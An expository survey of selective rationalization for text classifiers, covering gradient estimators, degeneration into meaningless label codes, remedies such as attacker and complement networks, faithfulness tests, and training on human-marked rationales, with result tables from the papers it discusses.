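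In a real model the mean loss is unknown, so the program has to estimate it, for instance from a running average of recent losses. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a way to stabilize training. Long texts make the problem worse, because a single loss has to serve as feedback on every word in the mask. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of sampled values, which slows convergence. Wu gives an example from a related task, in which a model trained with REINFORCE had to discover the grammatical structure of sentences. The structures it learned agreed with one another about as poorly as random ones.

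### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested their method on the BeerAdvocate reviews, with one model per aspect. A good rationale for the appearance rating should come from the sentences about appearance, and they used the 994 annotated reviews to check whether it did. Precision here is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect.

They compared the selector with two other ways of choosing words. One was a support vector machine that scored single words and word pairs. The other was a model that read the full text and took the words with the highest attention weights as the rationale.

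| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All the methods selected about 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for the other two aspects. The selector outperformed attention by a large margin without training on any marked words. Its precision was low in the early passes through the data, then rose steeply after a few rounds of trial and error.

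However, the measure is lenient because it counts any selected word in the right sentence as correct, even "the". The figures also don't measure how much of the relevant text the selector missed.

Getting this result also required filtering the data. People who like a beer's smell usually like its taste as well, and the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so a selector trained on the raw data could predict the smell rating from words about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted each aspect's rating from the others, and kept the reviews with the largest errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect out of 1.58 million. They dropped taste altogether because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 percent even in the selected reviews. This filtering needs separate ratings for several aspects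 of the same text, which an ordinary sentiment dataset doesn't have. Lei and colleagues also adjusted λ₁ until the rationales were neither too long nor too short.

A second experiment had no human rationales even for testing. Lei and colleagues used questions from AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, and trained the selector to shorten each question so that a search could still find similar ones. They scored the search by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear near the top of the list. The full question text scored 53.0 on the test set. The recurrent selector's excerpts scored 54.6 with about 12 percent of the words and 55.6 with about 33 percent, because selection removed distracting detail. The questions' titles, which users write as summaries, scored higher still, at 60.0.

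### Gumbel-Softmax and the straight-through trick

Later methods try to give the selector a more informative signal than one loss value per mask. They draw random numbers separately, then compute the mask from these numbers and the selector's output. With the random numbers held fixed, the program can calculate how a small change in a logit would change the result. Wu explains that this usually produces less noisy gradients than REINFORCE, because the program differentiates through the loss instead of using only its value.

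The mask still has to be smooth for this to work. Jang and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which Maddison and colleagues discovered independently. Suppose that the selector outputs the logits a for keeping a word and b for dropping it. The program draws two random numbers g and h from the Gumbel distribution, by computing −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. Keeping the word whenever a + g exceeds b + h gives exactly the intended probability. Gumbel-Softmax replaces this yes-or-no comparison with

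s = exp((a + g)/τ) / [exp((a + g)/τ) + exp((b + h)/τ)],

a number between 0 and 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how close s comes to a hard choice.

The table shows two draws. "Keep" leads by 0.2 in one and by 2 in the other. The slope is how much s changes per unit of a.

| Temperature | s for a lead of 0.2 | Slope | s for a lead of 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
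| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the high temperature, every draw gives a similar slope, but s is far from a real mask. The low temperature brings s close to a real mask, but the slope is large when the competing scores are nearly equal and almost zero otherwise, so the gradient varies greatly from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually during training.

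An explain-then-predict classifier needs exact zeros in its mask, so it cannot use s itself. The straight-through version rounds s to 0 or 1 when the predictor computes its output, but ignores the rounding and uses the slope of s when computing the gradient. Each word therefore gets its own signal, including the words that the mask dropped. These gradient estimates are biased, meaning that even the average of many of them differs from the true gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same compromise for this version, in which a lower temperature reduces the bias and increases the variance.

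In Jang and colleagues' tests, rounding raised the loss slightly on one task and much more on another. When a network with on/off units had to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, the test loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with Gumbel-Softmax and 59.3 with the straight-through version, which makes hard choices. When a network with on/off units had to model whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 105.0 and 111.5, so the straight-through version kept hardly any of the advantage over REINFORCE. These are image tasks with a few hundred units, so they only suggest what to expect for text.

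### A distribution with exact zeros

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoid the biased gradient by drawing masks from a distribution that is partly continuous and partly discrete. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs these two parameters for each word. The program draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

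k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a),

t = −0.1 + 1.2k,

m = min(1, max(0, t)).

The second line stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k ≈ 0.04 and t ≈ −0.06, so the multiplier is 0 and the word is removed. A draw of 0.9 gives t ≈ 1.08, so the word is kept in full, and a draw of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.575. With these parameters, about 16 percent of draws produce an exact zero and 21 percent an exact one. Bastings and colleagues call this the HardKuma distribution. A gradient exists except where t is exactly 0 or 1 before the third line is applied, and the probability of drawing either value is zero.

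Another benefit is that the researcher can set what share of the text to select. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the program can compute the expected number of selected words without sampling. Training then adjusts λ₁ automatically until the expected share matches the target. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same adjustment with Lei and colleagues' yes-or-no masks, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

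When both methods selected the same share of words in the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1 percent for appearance, 96.8 for smell and 89.8 for palate, against 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 for Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation of the older method. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with around 40 percent of the text selected, HardKuma had a test accuracy of 45.8 percent, against 42.2 for the older method and 47.4 for a classifier that used the full text. Better gradients thus recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the older method had lost.

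The remaining weakness is that some selected words can still have fractional multipliers. After training, the model uses the most likely of three outcomes for each word's multiplier: zero, one or a value in between.

### Choosing one sentence without sampling

The number of possible masks is so large only because the selector can choose any combination of words. A model that must choose exactly one sentence has only as many options as the text has sentences, so it can try them all. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) does this with a single BERT model. Given a factual claim and a Wikipedia passage, BERT reads the claim with one sentence at a time and predicts "supported" or "refuted" for each. It also makes one prediction from the claim alone.

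The prediction from each sentence has a loss and a confidence, which is its highest logit. The program converts the confidences into weights that add up to 1 and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. Every step of this calculation is smooth, so the model can be trained with ordinary gradients. Suppose one sentence has a loss of 0.1 and a confidence of 3, and another has a loss of 2.0 and a confidence of 1. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted sum is 0.33. Raising the first confidence to 5 would lower the sum to 0.13. Training therefore rewards confidence in sentences that lead to the right label. At test time, the model outputs the most confident sentence as the rationale, together with the label predicted from it.

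| Dataset | BERT on the full text (accuracy) | Best single sentence (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 |

On FEVER, the restriction barely reduces performance, and about 80 percent of the chosen sentences matched a human rationale. The MultiRC figure is less convincing, because a model that answers these multi-sentence questions correctly from one sentence has probably found a shortcut. Glockner and colleagues found that the chosen sentences often shared many words with the question and the answer. The results also depended on the random starting weights, and precision against human rationales had a standard deviation of 24.5 points over three runs.

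The method fails on Movie Reviews because critics weigh good points against bad ones. A negative review may contain a sentence that praises an actor, and during training the model must either label that sentence negative or learn to be less confident about praise. Glockner and colleagues' models correctly identified 93 percent of the negative reviews but only 32 percent of the positive ones. The method also needs a lot of memory, since every sentence of a text must pass through BERT in the same training step. Trying all ordered combinations of several sentences this way is infeasible.

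### The chicken-and-egg problem

Even with smooth gradients, the selector and predictor are hard to train together. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs useful words to become competent, but neither is available at the start of training. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) traces to the objective itself a related trap, which better gradient estimates do not remove. If the predictor has adapted to a poor selection, a better one raises the loss at first, so training does not push the selector to change.

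FRESH avoids the problem by taking rationales from a classifier that has already been trained. Dai and Goebel instead use an explain-then-predict model as a teacher in their method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), which appeared at ICML in 2026. They first train a large model from labels alone, using straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and a penalty on the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target. A smaller student model then trains on the same label-only objective, weighted 0.3, and on a second term, weighted 0.7, that measures how far its keep-or-drop probabilities and predicted label differ from the teacher's. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the teacher's selections start out vague and become more definite.

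Dai and Goebel tested the method on IMDB film reviews with BERT models of three sizes, using the largest, BERT Base, as the teacher. The rationale models selected about 10 percent of each review. Each figure is the average accuracy of ten runs.

| Model size | Standard classifier | Rationale model, labels only | Rationale model with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 91.2 | (teacher) |
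| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Without a teacher, the loss of accuracy grows from 0.2 to 1.4 points as the model shrinks. With a teacher, the small rationale models outperform standard classifiers of the same size that read the whole review. This doesn't show that reading less is better, because the standard classifiers had no teacher and might well have improved too if they had learned from a large classifier.

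IMDB is also an easy case, because a tenth of a review is nearly enough to classify it. Dai and Goebel ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with models that select about 15 percent of the picture. The largest model scored 2.0 points below the standard classifier, the middle one 9.2 points below and the smallest 17.1 points below.

The results on photographs also show which part of the teaching matters. The middle-sized model reached 88.9 percent accuracy alone, 96.8 percent with the full method and 96.7 percent when it learned only the teacher's selections. When it learned only the teacher's predictions, accuracy fell to 70.2 percent. Finding the right selection is evidently the hard part, and a model that has it can learn the labels easily. But the large model must still be trained from labels alone before it can teach the smaller one.

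### The bill compared with a standard classifier

Label-only training removes the need to mark rationales, but it requires more computation and tuning and reduces accuracy. The most predictable drawback is the need for a second network. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) uses two BERT models for each rationale model and one for the full-text classifier. Dai and Goebel trained rationale models for 35 passes through the data and standard classifiers for 20. Using two networks and 1.75 times as many passes takes roughly 3.5 times the computation, not counting the teacher. After training, each prediction still requires running both networks. *FR* (2022) shares one encoder (the part of the network that turns words into vectors) between selector and predictor, which cuts the number of parameters by about half, but the text still has to go through the encoder twice.

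Tuning can take more computation than any single training run. A standard classifier has no λ₁ or λ₂, and small changes in these can ruin a rationale model. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports that strengthening the penalty on switches quickly led to models that selected every word or none. This happens partly because REINFORCE provides a weak training signal, which a strong penalty easily overpowers. For the AskUbuntu experiment, Lei and colleagues' settings for λ₁, λ₂ and one other parameter allow 24 combinations. Dai and Goebel tried six weights for the length penalty with each of the three BERT sizes and aimed for ten runs per setting, or about 180 training runs for one parameter on one dataset. They used up to 120 graphics processors at once, although each run fitted on one.

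Lei and colleagues, like Dai and Goebel, chose among these runs by the training objective on held-out texts, which needs no annotation. But a low loss doesn't show whether the selected words make sense to a person. *FR* points out that researchers who add further penalties to keep the rationales meaningful have to check the effect against human rationales, which are expensive and usually exist only for a small test set. Tuning can therefore bring back some of the annotation cost that label-only training avoids.

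The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* retests Lei and colleagues' design on two datasets. On Movie Reviews, the design's F1 score for the label was 0.930, twice as far from a perfect score as a standard classifier's 0.965. The second dataset contains abstracts of papers about invasive species, to be classified by the hypothesis they address. There the design scored 0.753 and the standard classifier 0.776, but results on this dataset vary from run to run, so the smaller gap is less certain. The paper's own model keeps its accuracy because it classifies the full text, but learning the rationales still requires a second pass through the network at each training step and more passes through the data.

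A classifier can also be accurate while its rationales are poor. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) collects results for two label-only methods built on BERT. Their rationales for the appearance of beers reached F1 scores of 20.5 and 28.6 out of 100 against human rationales, much worse than Lei and colleagues' design with small recurrent networks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* still described poor rationales from pretrained models as an open problem in 2025. Dai and Goebel reported high accuracies with BERT but did not measure agreement with human rationales, so their results don't contradict this. They reject such agreement as an objective standard and give the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. In their view, the hospital's name would be a good rationale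 because it reveals what the model learned from biased data.

That defence applies only when the selector exposes a real pattern in the data. Label-only training also allows the selector to pick arbitrary words as a signal to the predictor. A model trained this way can also fail to learn, as happened on two tasks in the ERASER comparison by DeYoung and colleagues.

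## When the selector and predictor agree on meaningless words

The label-only objective does not require the selected words to mean anything. One reviewer in the BeerAdvocate data writes of a beer's smell that "stale cereal grains dominate". A model of Lei and colleagues' design correctly labels the review negative, but the rationale it selects is a single hyphen. *FR* uses this example to illustrate degeneration, the failure in which the selector and predictor come to use meaningless words as a code for the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe it as encoding the label in trivial information such as punctuation or position. The architecture cannot prevent such a code, and ordinary training can produce one gradually.

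### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and all of them contain a full stop. The full stop carries no information about the label. But the selector reads the whole review, so even with random starting weights its probability of keeping the full stop varies from review to review, and by accident it may be higher in positive ones. Say that after some training the selector keeps the full stop in 90 positive and 10 negative reviews. Then

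P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 100/200 = 0.5,

P(positive | the selector kept the full stop) = 90/100 = 0.9.

The predictor receives only rationales, so it learns the second figure. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when the full stop is present and 0.1 when it is missing, and gets 180 of the 200 labels right.

The selector then learns from this predictor's loss. In the ten positive reviews where the selector dropped the full stop, the correct class has a probability of 0.1, so the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Keeping the full stop would cut the loss to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the selector to keep the full stop in those ten reviews and to drop it from the ten negative reviews where it was kept. If the counts move to 98 and 2, the predictor's confidence rises to 0.98, which strengthens the push further. The length penalty also favours this code,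 because one full stop is about as short as a rationale can be. The predictor gains little by learning words like "tedious", which would also reveal the label, because it can already infer the label from punctuation.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to an approximation in earlier work. Researchers had treated pairs of rationale and label as samples from the data, even though one particular selector had filtered that data. Cleaning the dataset doesn't help, because the link between word and label arises during training. Lei and colleagues could reduce the correlation between a beer's smell and taste ratings by choosing their reviews carefully, because that correlation was already in the data.

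The predictor also learns faster than the selector, because it only has to fit whatever it receives while the selector has to search an enormous number of masks. *FR* tested different learning rates for the two networks in Lei and colleagues' design and found the best rationales when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

### Accurate labels from random fragments

To test how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective and kept only the terms for length and coherence. The selector then picked an effectively random 10 percent of each beer review. A predictor trained to judge smell from these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a classifier that read the full text. To check whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to explain this, the researchers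 also gave them to the full-text classifier, which got about 58 percent right, where guessing would give 50.

The 58 percent may understate how much sentiment the fragments held, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points. The predictor's accuracy also did not carry over to validation reviews, which suggests that it had memorised chance patterns in the training fragments. A settled code like the full stop would carry over, since the selector would apply it to new reviews too. The experiment supports the first half of the account, in which the predictor learns a meaningless pattern. It doesn't test the second half, in which the selector strengthens that pattern, because nothing pushed this selector to do so.

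### An attacker that looks for the code

Liu and colleagues add a third network, the attacker, which selects words that make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review and make the predictor label it positive. If the predictor relies on "superb", this error is harder to cause, because few negative reviews contain the word.

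Training alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker adjusts its weights to push the predictor towards the wrong class. In the other, the selector and predictor train on their usual objective, and the predictor gets an additional loss term,

cross-entropy([0.5, 0.5], f(attacker's selection)),

which is lowest when the predictor gives both classes a probability of 0.5. This term teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's selection as noise.

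In the example above, suppose the attacker picks the full stop in all 100 negative reviews. The predictor then receives a lone full stop 200 times: 90 times with the target "positive", 10 times with "negative" and 100 times with a target split evenly between the two. The total loss is lowest when the predictor gives "positive" a probability of (90 + 50)/200 = 0.70, down from 0.90. For a word that occurs only in positive reviews, this probability can still approach 1, so training now pushes the selector towards such words.

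The term reduces the reward for using a code but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor will keep a confidence of at least 0.75 in a truly positive phrase, even if the phrase is equally common in negative reviews, and they offer this as reassurance about texts with mixed sentiment. But the same calculation also gives 0.75, or (100 + 50)/200, for a full stop that the selector keeps in every positive review and no negative one.

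They tested the method on three aspects of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, using small recurrent networks. The table gives F1 scores against human rationales when the models select about 10 percent of the text. The table also includes Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, either fine-tuned on the class labels or prompted with two worked examples.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' design | Same, with attacker | *FR* | *FR* with attacker | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
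|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
| Beer: smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 16.4 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

The attacker improved both designs on every dataset, and also on the beer reviews when the models selected 20 or 30 percent. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so a gain of 0.2 points means little by itself. The improvement in all 24 comparisons is better evidence. Against Lei and colleagues' design without the additional term, the attacker flipped the label in a large majority of cases. With the term, it succeeded about half the time, as it would against a predictor that guessed.

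The small models beat Llama on smell, palate and location, and Llama leads on the other three. But when *FR* with the attacker could select 20 percent of the text, it scored 82.7 on appearance, compared with Llama's 60.2. The comparison is loose because Llama had no length limit. On two of the hotel datasets, about half of the fine-tuned model's answers did not include a class, so Liu and colleagues do not report its accuracy. The Llama model tested also has only eight billion parameters and dates from 2024, so its results give little indication of how current language models would do.

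### A third network for the leftover words

An earlier repair starts from the words that the selector leaves out. If the rationale is a full stop, "tedious" and "mess" are still in the rest of the review, and another classifier could easily predict the label from them. Yu and colleagues therefore train a complement predictor on the leftover words. The selector pays a penalty unless this network does clearly worse than the main predictor:

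penalty = max(0, L(rationale) − L(leftover) + h),

where L is the prediction loss and h is the margin that the researcher requires. With h = 0.5 and a loss of 0.10 for both networks, the penalty is 0.5. If the selector moves "tedious" and "mess" into the rationale and the remaining words give no clue, the complement predictor can only guess between two classes. Its loss rises to 0.69 and the penalty falls to zero.

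Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises their objective if it is sufficient, short and coherent, and leaves little information in the unselected words. The proof doesn't guarantee that such a selection exists, or that training will find it if it does. For example, a long review may repeat its verdict so often that no 10 percent of its words can contain all the evidence.

They also tried giving the selector the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. On its own, this makes it easier for the selector and predictor to learn a code, because the selector only has to pass the label on. In a review of a beer that looked "like swamp water", the selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no" as the rationale. When they added the complement predictor, it chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

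Later comparisons are less favourable to the three-network design. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists results for the two-network and three-network designs on three beer aspects at three rationale lengths. Adding the third network raised F1 in six of the nine settings, for instance from 20.3 to 32.6 for short rationales about smell. It lowered F1 in the other three, including a drop from 29.3 to 14.0 for long rationales about appearance. The third network can stop the selector and predictor from agreeing on a code, but it can also make training less stable, because the selector is trained to improve one network's predictions and worsen another's while both networks keep changing.

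### Giving the predictor the full text during training

Other repairs make the predictor less dependent on the selector's early choices. Huang and colleagues first train a teacher classifier on full reviews. The predictor then learns to match the teacher's output and to produce similar internal features for the rationale and the full text. Adding this to an existing method that gives the selector the class label raised F1 on all six beer and hotel datasets, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. Training requires the teacher and an extra pass over the full text, but the finished predictor still receives only the rationale.

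*FR* gets a similar effect by sharing one encoder between selector and predictor. The encoder has to represent the full text well enough for the selector to choose from it, so it cannot adapt entirely to hyphens. Sharing the encoder also forces both networks to learn at the same speed. The paper gives a proof that, at the best solution, the encoder represents any two uninformative rationales identically, so the predictor could not read a code from them. The proof's weakness is that it assumes training has reached the best solution, whereas degeneration happens when training gets stuck at a different one.

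In Liu and colleagues' tests, *FR* produced better rationales than Lei and colleagues' design in ten of twelve settings. The largest gain was on beer smell with 20 percent of the text selected, where F1 rose from 49.8 to 69.4. It did worse only on palate, at two of the three lengths. The attacker improved *FR* everywhere, so sharing an encoder probably doesn't remove every meaningless pattern.

### Why pre-trained models do worse

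A stronger encoder can find worse rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* reports F1 scores on beer smell for three encoders in Lei and colleagues' design: 41.8 for a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 for a three-layer one, and 32.0 for BERT.

The paper attributes this to the way a transformer mixes information between words, which makes the vectors within a text very similar by the last layer. In BERT and two related models, the researchers measured a sharp drop in the differences between these vectors at the final layer. A selector using these vectors has trouble distinguishing "stale" from a full stop. The paper uses "degeneration" for any poor rationale that still yields the right label, including one about the wrong aspect of the beer, and "failure" for rationales made of meaningless words. BERT was more prone to both.

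The proposed fix, PLMR, splits one twelve-layer BERT model between the two tasks. The first seven layers form the selector and the last five the predictor. This lets the selector choose words while their vectors are still distinct. The selector's last two layers discard words in stages so that irrelevant ones stop influencing the rest. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and an extra term in the objective encourages it to do at least as well on the rationale. With about 10 percent of the text selected, the BERT-based methods compare as follows.

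| Method | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: F1 | Smell: accuracy | Smell: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 91.5 | 25.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| *FR* | 93.5 | 31.8 | 88.0 | 39.5 |
| PLMR without the reward term | 92.3 | 55.0 | 86.3 | 59.5 |
| PLMR | 98.2 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing the layers between the selector and the predictor and discarding words early. In the full-text pass, the predictor reuses the selector's vectors, but doing the same with the rationale would break the guarantee that excluded words can't affect the prediction.

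### One network that never learns from its own rationales

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* removes the conditions for a code between selector and predictor by using one transformer for both jobs. The model classifies the unaltered text and gives each word a score between 0 and 1 for each class. Training makes two copies of the text, one with the low-scoring words faded towards a blank and the other with the high-scoring words faded. Both copies go back through the same model, and training adjusts the scores so that the first copy yields the correct label and the second gives that class only a small probability.

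The model never trains to classify these altered copies, so it cannot learn from them that a full stop means "positive". The table gives F1 against human rationales when each method selects as many words as the annotators did. All the methods use BERT or a biomedical version of it.

| Method | Movie Reviews | Abstracts on invasive species |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks (Lei and colleagues) | 0.508 | 0.270 |
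| Three networks (Yu and colleagues) | 0.465 | 0.286 |
| Single self-trained network | 0.544 | 0.416 |
| Network trained on human rationales | 0.626 | 0.509 |

The gain is much larger on the abstracts, partly because some of them belong to several classes and the single network can mark different words for each class. But the design loses the exclusion guarantee, because it predicts the label from the full text.

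### How a developer would notice

High accuracy doesn't rule out degeneration, because the predictor can classify texts correctly from meaningless words if the selector's choice of words signals the label. In the BERT results above, Lei and colleagues' design and PLMR without its reward term differ by less than one point in accuracy on appearance, but their rationale F1 scores are 25.2 and 55.0. On hotel service, the attacker raised F1 from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent, so a developer choosing between those two models by accuracy would pick the one with the worse rationales.

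A reader can spot a lone hyphen in the rationales immediately, but other codes are harder to see. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, developed a test that doesn't require reading the rationales but passes them to an outside predictor, a classifier trained on full texts and without the selector. The outside predictor should do nearly as well as the model's own predictor if the words carry the evidence, and badly if they carry a private code. Holvoet calls the difference in accuracy between the two predictors the degree of unfaithfulness.

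The experiments used FEVER because judging whether a passage supports a claim requires seeing the claim. A BERT classifier that saw only the passages reached 53 percent validation accuracy, barely better than guessing. Holvoet trained one explain-then-predict design fourteen times, using different random seeds and rationales of 10 or 20 percent of the input. Four of these runs show how much the results can vary (all figures are percentages).

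| Rationale length and seed | Share of the claim selected | Accuracy | Outside predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, seed 15 | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| 10 percent, seed 11 | 2 | 85 | 49 |
| 20 percent, seed 10 | 93 | 88 | 88 |
| 20 percent, seed 15 | 4 | 86 | 49 |

In four of the fourteen runs, the outside predictor did no better than chance. Its lack of training on fragments is unlikely to explain this, because it handled the fragments from the good runs well. Test accuracy also fell to 75 and 77 percent in the two degenerate runs in the table, but it did not fall in another run where the outside predictor classified only 55 percent of the rationales correctly. A developer who trains a model once therefore cannot tell which kind of run it was without a check like this.

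Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing any word of the claim. The best models selected no words from it and still reached 82 percent accuracy. For a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the rationale was mostly the word "papua" repeated, and the label was correct. An ordinary model selected a readable phrase from the same claim and got the label wrong. Holvoet could not work out how the selected words conveyed the label by reading the rationales. A post-hoc method needed too much computation to give a clear answer.

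The same test can also be used in training to reduce unfaithfulness. Holvoet added a loss term for the squared difference between the model's output and the outside predictor's output on the same rationale. The average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for rationales of 10 percent, and from 0.11 to 0.03 for 20 percent. Some of this drop is automatic, because the training reduces the disagreement that the test measures. But the rationales also contained at least 59 percent of the claim in all ten runs, which the new term doesn't directly reward. The study covers only one design, and on MultiRC, its second dataset, the models were too inaccurate for the test to reveal much.

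### Human rationales as the remaining check

The outside predictor and the attacker can show that a rationale carries a code, but not whether a readable rationale concerns the right thing, such as the smell of the beer instead of its taste. To check that, someone has to mark the relevant words in at least some texts. For this reason, Liu and colleagues evaluate their method by its agreement with human rationales rather than by accuracy.

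Even a test for meaningless rationales may need human annotation. Counting function words such as "the" and "of" would need none, but it could flag a reasonable rationale like "a mess from the start", in which three of the five words are function words. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* counts a rationale as a failure if the predicted label is correct, the rationale covers at most 20 percent of the human-marked words, and punctuation and function words make up at least 30 percent of the rationale. By this definition, 47.7 percent of BERT's rationales for beer smell were failures. Raising the 30 percent threshold to 50 percent cut the figure to 12.4 percent.

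Agreement with human rationales can also be a misleading measure of a selector. The annotated beer reviews for appearance include 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones, so a selector that chose only a hyphen from every negative review would lose almost no F1. A selector can also score low despite choosing good evidence, because annotators leave some of it unmarked. In an example from Holvoet, the claim is that Emmanuel Macron refused to work as an investment banker. A selector that chose the sentence about his job at Rothschild would score zero because the annotators had marked a different sentence.

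Choosing which version of a model to keep, like tuning the penalties, can depend on annotation. For the abstracts on invasive species, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* bases this choice partly on agreement with human rationales, checked after every pass through the data. This kind of checking needs few annotations compared with annotating a training set. The hotel cleanliness data, for example, has human rationales for 200 test reviews and only labels for its roughly 150,000 training reviews. But a developer with a new dataset has to pay for a similar set of rationales before knowing whether training on labels alone has worked.

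## Training the selector on human rationales

If people have marked the rationale in every training text, the selector can learn which words to keep directly from their marks, rather than from the predictor's success or failure. It learns to predict whether the annotator marked each word.

### One target per word

Suppose again that a person marks "is a tedious mess" in the review "The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess". The target t is 0 for the first seven words and 1 for the last four. The selector gives each word a probability p of belonging to the rationale, and the cross-entropy loss for that word is

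loss(p, t) = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

If p is 0.60 for both "tedious" and "charming", the losses are −ln 0.60 = 0.51 and −ln 0.40 = 0.92. The derivative of the loss with respect to a word's logit is p − t, so it is −0.40 for "tedious" and +0.60 for "charming". Gradient descent raises p for "tedious" and lowers it for "charming". Every word gets an exact gradient at every step, whereas label-only training has to estimate gradients from sampled masks or smooth approximations. The selector also needs no penalties on length or switches, because the human rationales show how much to select.

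The main difficulty is that most words are not in the rationale. In the ERASER training sets of DeYoung and colleagues, human rationales cover 20 percent of the text in FEVER, 17 percent in MultiRC, 9 percent in Movie Reviews and 1.3 percent in Evidence Inference, a collection of clinical trial reports. Early in training, a selector that cannot yet distinguish rationale words from the rest does best by giving every word the same low probability. On Movie Reviews that probability is about 0.09, which rounds to zero, so the mask is empty. The selector would still classify about 91 percent of the words correctly, despite finding no evidence.

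Zhang and colleagues correct the imbalance by weighting each word by the inverse of its group's share of the text. In the example, the four marked words each get a weight of 11/4 = 2.75 and the other seven each get 11/7 = 1.57, so each group has a total weight of 11. With 9 percent of a review marked, the weights are about 10.7 and 1.1. The penalty for missing a marked word is then about ten times the penalty for adding an unmarked one, so the selector tends to select more words. The formula printed in their paper multiplies by the number of words in the group instead of dividing by it, which would make the imbalance worse and is presumably a slip. DeYoung and colleagues correct the imbalance for whole sentences by drawing a new random sample of unmarked sentences for each pass through the data.

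### A pipeline of two separately trained networks

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of training to long documents in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. They hired doctors to write 10,137 questions about 2,419 trial reports, which average 4,200 words. Each question is whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change an outcome, compared with another treatment. The doctors also marked the passage that supports the answer.

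The selector in their pipeline is a small recurrent network that classifies each sentence as evidence or not. In one version it also receives the question, because a single report often gives different answers for different outcomes. A second network then predicts the answer from the selected sentences alone.

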